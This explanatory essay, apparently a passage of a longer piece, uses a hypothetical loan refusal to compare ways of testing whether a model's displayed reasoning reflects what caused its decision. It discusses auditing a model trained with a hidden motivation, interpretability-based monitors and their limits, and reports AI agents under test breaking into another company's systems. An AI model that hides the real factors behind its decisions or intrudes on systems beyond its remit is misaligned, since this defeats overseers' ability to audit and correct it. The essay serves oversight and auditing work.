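If the model always gave the same output for the same file, one rerun would settle Ana's case, which is a good reason for lenders to choose repeatable settings where they can. If outputs vary, she can learn only that there is about a 34% chance (42 in 124) that her refusal depended on her postcode, or a higher chance if the postcode sometimes helps. A regulator deciding whether to investigate the lender doesn't need to know which refusals were affected.

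### What each check can find

The table compares the counterfactual test with three alternatives.

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | The same system and the original input | Whether a chosen factor changes decisions | Factors nobody thinks to vary |
| Editing the trace | The raw trace, and a model that will continue from an edited version | Whether a written step affects the answer | Factors absent from the trace |
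| Examining internal activity | The model's weights and specialist tools | Influences that the model never wrote down | Influences that the tools overlook or misdescribe |
| Using a directly readable model | A simpler model that makes the decision itself | How every input counts | What an input stands in for |

The result of the counterfactual test depends heavily on what the tester changes. If the file also contains Ana's street, her landlord's name or the branch where she applied, the model may still infer where she lives. Changing only the postcode would then underestimate the effect of her address. It could also create an unrealistic application, with a street in one town and a postcode in another, which the model might refuse for that reason. A careful tester would change all the details that reveal the location and try several other areas.

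A two-sided explanation might help an employee notice a bad refusal, but it doesn't replace any of these checks, because it doesn't test what caused the decision.

### Editing the trace

A researcher can edit a trace by deleting or rewriting one step, then have the model continue from the altered text and check whether the answer changes. In an extreme version, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer rarely changes, the written steps probably had little effect on it.

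Barez and colleagues describe an example from Lanham and colleagues in which a model explained that the square root of 144 is 12. When the researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12. It could have memorized the answer or reached it by another calculation. Models often have several ways to reach the same result, and when researchers block one, another can take over, which is called the Hydra effect. The model might therefore normally use the deleted step, even though it can reach the answer without it.

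A changed answer is ambiguous too. Suppose someone deletes "her debts are too high" from Ana's trace and the model then approves the loan. The deleted sentence may have caused the original refusal, or the model may have behaved unpredictably because the edited trace is unlike anything it would write itself. Barez and colleagues regard separating these two explanations as an unsolved problem.

In Ana's case, this test could provide useful evidence about the debt sentence. It is much less useful for the postcode, because the model wrote no sentence about the postcode to delete.

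### Examining the model's internal activity

Between reading Ana's file and writing an answer, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can alter these, for instance by suppressing the activations that correspond to a written step, to see whether the answer changes. This could show that "her debts are too high" corresponds to something that affected the refusal. Barez and colleagues call a trace causal if its steps pass such a test. This is a weaker standard than faithfulness because a causal trace can still omit other factors.

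According to Barez and colleagues, the more detailed of these methods are demanding and scale poorly to large models, while the less demanding ones give coarse results or show only that an activation and a concept tend to occur together. They suggest using the more demanding methods to collect examples of causal and non-causal traces, then training another model to tell the two kinds apart by their wording. It is not yet known whether such a model would learn anything meaningful.

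Another approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a model. The first is the model being examined. The second turns one of the first copy's activations into text, and the third tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the second and third copies for accurate reconstructions, on the theory that a text containing enough information to rebuild the activation must describe it well.

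Anthropic tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which caused odd behaviour such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with the translations, but without the training data behind the behaviour, identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts. Without the translations, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for studying the model's internals.

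The translations can also be wrong. Some mention phrases that aren't in the text the model was reading. These errors are easy to catch, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for general themes rather than relying on single claims, and tries to confirm its findings by other methods. The technique also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it translates, so it is impractical to use on every token of a long transcript.

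The company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has nevertheless made such tools a priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from full explanations by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

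One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Internal methods would be most valuable for such models, but they can't yet dependably replace readable traces. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and their limits are poorly understood.

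For Ana's loan, a translation might contain something like "applicant from a high-default area". That would be a good reason to run the counterfactual test on her postcode, but the lender shouldn't treat it as proof. The translation is also fluent text from a model, so relying on it alone would repeat the mistake of relying on the trace.

### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can understand directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. The scorecard that gave Ana 59 points can be understood directly. Anyone who has it can see how many points her postcode earned her and calculate whether a different postcode would have taken her past the pass mark. Since the points determine the decision, the explanation can't differ from how the model works.

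The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Barez and colleagues write that language models designed to have more readable internals tend to perform worse, and would currently have to be impractically large to match an ordinary model. But a lender's credit model doesn't need to generate text or code, so these results are weak evidence of how much accuracy the lender would lose by using a scorecard.

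The lender could find out by testing both systems on past loans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reasoning model correctly predicts whether 880 of 1,000 borrowers repaid, and the scorecard gets 865 right. The additional 15 mistakes would matter, because some could mean refusing people who would have repaid. The lender would have to weigh that against being able to explain and correct every decision. (The comparison would also be incomplete, since the lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

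If the difference were this small, a scorecard would probably be better for Ana's loan. The case for a scorecard is weaker when the decision depends on long documents or unusual circumstances that don't fit a few categories. A lender could also use both, with a language model copying her income and debts from her documents and a scorecard making the decision. Staff could then check the copied figures against the documents without needing the model's account of how it read them.

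A readable model can still be unfair. If the lender removed the postcode but kept the branch where people applied, the branch might have much the same effect. The scorecard would show how many points the branch was worth but not that it stood in for a neighbourhood.

### Who can run these checks?

When the provider hides the raw trace, the lender can still run the counterfactual test. It can't edit a trace it holds only in encrypted form, and editing the summary would be pointless if the answering model never received it. The main hosted services also don't give customers access to activations. The lender could switch to a scorecard or an open-weight model. An open-weight model would let it edit traces and examine activations if it had the expertise.

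The provider can run all the tests on its own model, but it would need the lender's instructions and data to reproduce Ana's refusal. It also has a commercial interest in the result. An outside auditor can run the counterfactual test if it has access to the lender's system. It would also need the provider's cooperation to edit the trace or examine the model's internals.

Outside reviewers don't always get that much access. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed part of Anthropic's account of the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked solely from the company's internal report and that Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions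 during the publication process. They expect different terms in future. A review based only on a company's own report can test the company's argument but not the evidence behind it.

Ana has the fewest ways to check the stated reason. She could submit copies of her application with other postcodes, but that would mean giving the lender false information. If the lender gave her a scorecard, she could check it by hand.

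### The records a rerun needs

The lender can repeat Ana's decision only if it has kept enough information to recreate it. At a minimum, it needs:

- the exact text it sent to the model, including its own instructions
- any documents or data that the system looked up
- the model version and settings
- the decision and the displayed reason

A raw trace would be needed for editing but not for the counterfactual test.

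Ordinary logs often lack some of this information. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's tutorial lists several choices that make sense to engineers but cause trouble later. A company may log only one request in a hundred, which leaves a 99% chance that Ana's refusal is missing. It may store a hash of the prompt, a short code that can confirm whether two texts match but can't be turned back into the text. It may also record that a service answered but not which version, or delete everything after 30 days.

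Even a perfect log is not enough if the model is no longer available. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR's investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. That was a research model, but providers also retire commercial ones. If Ana complains after her lender's provider has retired the model, running her file on its successor would test a different system. The lender could ask in its contract for continued access to old versions, or run counterfactual tests before it starts using a model and at regular intervals afterward.

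An international standard may make logs more consistent. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and includes an information model, a shared way to structure the records. Under its scope, organisations should use it with a risk management system. The scope doesn't mention reasoning traces. Voting on an earlier draft ended in February 2026, and the final draft went to a ballot on 28 August, ComplexDiscovery reports. A standards catalogue listed 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. If that date holds, companies will have the standard about six months before the AI Act's logging rules start to apply to systems such as the lender's.

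A standard log format would help auditors compare lenders, but Ana mainly needs the log to contain enough information to rerun her application. A record showing only that a "loan decision" event took place at 10:42 would be of little use to her.

### Labels and published scores

The easiest improvement is to label displayed reasoning accurately. Ana's screen could read: "Another model wrote this summary of text the system generated before its decision. The summary may leave out factors that affected the decision." The label would take up two lines and reveal no trade secrets.

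Some readers would ignore the label, as they ignore other warnings. Others might take "summary" to mean that the full version was accurate. The label could also lead people to dismiss useful reasoning. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case. They respond that such explanations can also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. A good label needn't stop the doctor from using the explanation, since it only warns against treating the explanation as a complete account of what the model did. But the label wouldn't help Ana identify the missing factor.

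Barez and colleagues also want people who use traces as explanations in critical fields to publish tests of whether the traces are faithful. They don't say which tests to require or what result would be good enough. Ana's lender could report that its displayed reasons mentioned the postcode in at most 4 of about 42 refusals that depended on it (roughly 10%), which would tell her far more than a general warning.

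A company could pick a scoring method that gives flattering figures, as it could with hint tests. A provider's score on mathematics problems also may not apply to loans. Barez and colleagues think traces may be more faithful on difficult tasks, where the model needs the written steps, than on easy ones. To measure faithfulness on each task, the lender would have to run extensive tests on many traces, and repeat them whenever it changed models.

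A company could also improve its score without improving its explanations. If the lender instructed its model to mention the postcode every time, all 42 affected refusals would mention it, and so would the 82 that did not depend on it. The score would rise to 100%, but Ana would be no better able to tell whether her postcode mattered. The lender should also publish how often the reasons mention a factor that makes no difference, which it could estimate from files where changing the postcode does not change the decision.

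If lenders published scores only for displayed reasoning, a lender could avoid a bad score by displaying no reasons. But it could still publish the postcode's effect on decisions, the 21-point difference, whether or not its model writes any reasoning. Few lenders would volunteer a number like that, since it would invite complaints and lawsuits, so a regulator would probably have to require it.
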